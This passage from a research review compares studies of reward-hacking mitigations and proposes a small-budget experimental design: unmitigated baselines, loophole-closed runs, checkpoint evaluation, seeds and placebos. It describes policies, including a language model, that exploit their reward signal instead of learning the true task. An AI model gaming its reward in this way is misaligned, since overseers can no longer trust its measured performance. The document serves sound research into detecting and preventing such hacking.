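| Laidlaw and colleagues | True score | All but the language model | Yes | Not reported | Not reported |
| Opryshko and colleagues | True score | Yes | Method only | Curves only | One fixed stopping point |
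| Beigi and colleagues, *Adversarial Reward Auditing* | True score for code | Not reported | Method only | Curves only | Not reported |
| Deng, Huang and colleagues | Yes | Trained, but score not reported | Method only | Yes | Yes, using peak scores |
| Beigi and colleagues, *IR³* | True score in one test | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Equal response length only |

We shouldn't add up each study's answers into a total. Deng, Huang and colleagues have more favorable answers than Laidlaw and colleagues, but they describe their workshop paper as preliminary, while the older paper has five seeds and tests its baselines much more completely. How much a missing answer matters also depends on the result. When a policy performs as well as one trained on the true reward, as Opryshko and colleagues' did, a matched comparison adds little, but a longer run could still change the conclusion.

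### Why researchers leave controls out

The most obvious reason is the cost of computing. For the pandemic task alone, Laidlaw and colleagues' tests of penalty strength took 315 training runs. That is possible with small simulated environments, but the same design would be far too expensive for most research groups to use with large language models. *Adversarial Reward Auditing* lists about 72 hours of training on eight GPUs and already covers three models, three problems and seven baselines. Even with small agents, Opryshko and colleagues' method slowed training in the robot tasks by a factor of 1.8 to 4.2.

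Some tasks also have no reliable measure of true performance. Laidlaw and colleagues treated a larger reward model as the true reward for their language model, but found that with enough training the language model could exploit it too. They therefore left out the run trained on the true reward. A second language model provided a partial check by comparing responses directly. It may share some of the same biases, but it revealed the failed seed.

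Some comparisons missing from published studies would take little extra compute. Measuring the starting score requires no training, and comparing against an early-stopped run requires only saved checkpoints. Researchers may leave these out because they usually compare methods at the end of training, and the unmitigated run looks worst then.

### Where to start with a small budget

With enough compute for about twelve runs, we would start with one run without mitigation and one without the loophole, and save ten checkpoints from each. If the model never hacks in the first run or barely improves in the second, we can't use the environment to tell reduced hacking from reduced learning, and we should change it before testing an intervention.

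The next step is to test the unmitigated checkpoints with the loophole open and with it closed. Sampling five responses to each of Wong and colleagues' 238 held-out problems, at ten checkpoints and under both conditions, would require 23,800 responses. That is less than a quarter of the rollouts in one of their training runs, and it requires no weight updates. The result gives a first estimate of how well early stopping would work.

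We would then add two more seeds for each of these runs and use the remaining six runs for the intervention, with three seeds at each of two strengths. With three seeds, we can detect a large loss of learning but can't establish that hacking will never appear. If the intervention looks promising, we would use any additional compute to extend its best runs past the expected delay rather than try another variant. Next, we would add a placebo, especially for methods that shrink rewards or drop data.

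When only people can judge true performance, we can have experts check a random sample of responses. With 300 responses from a checkpoint, the standard error of the success rate is at most 2.9 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect an intervention that has prevented most of the learning, but not to rank two similar methods.
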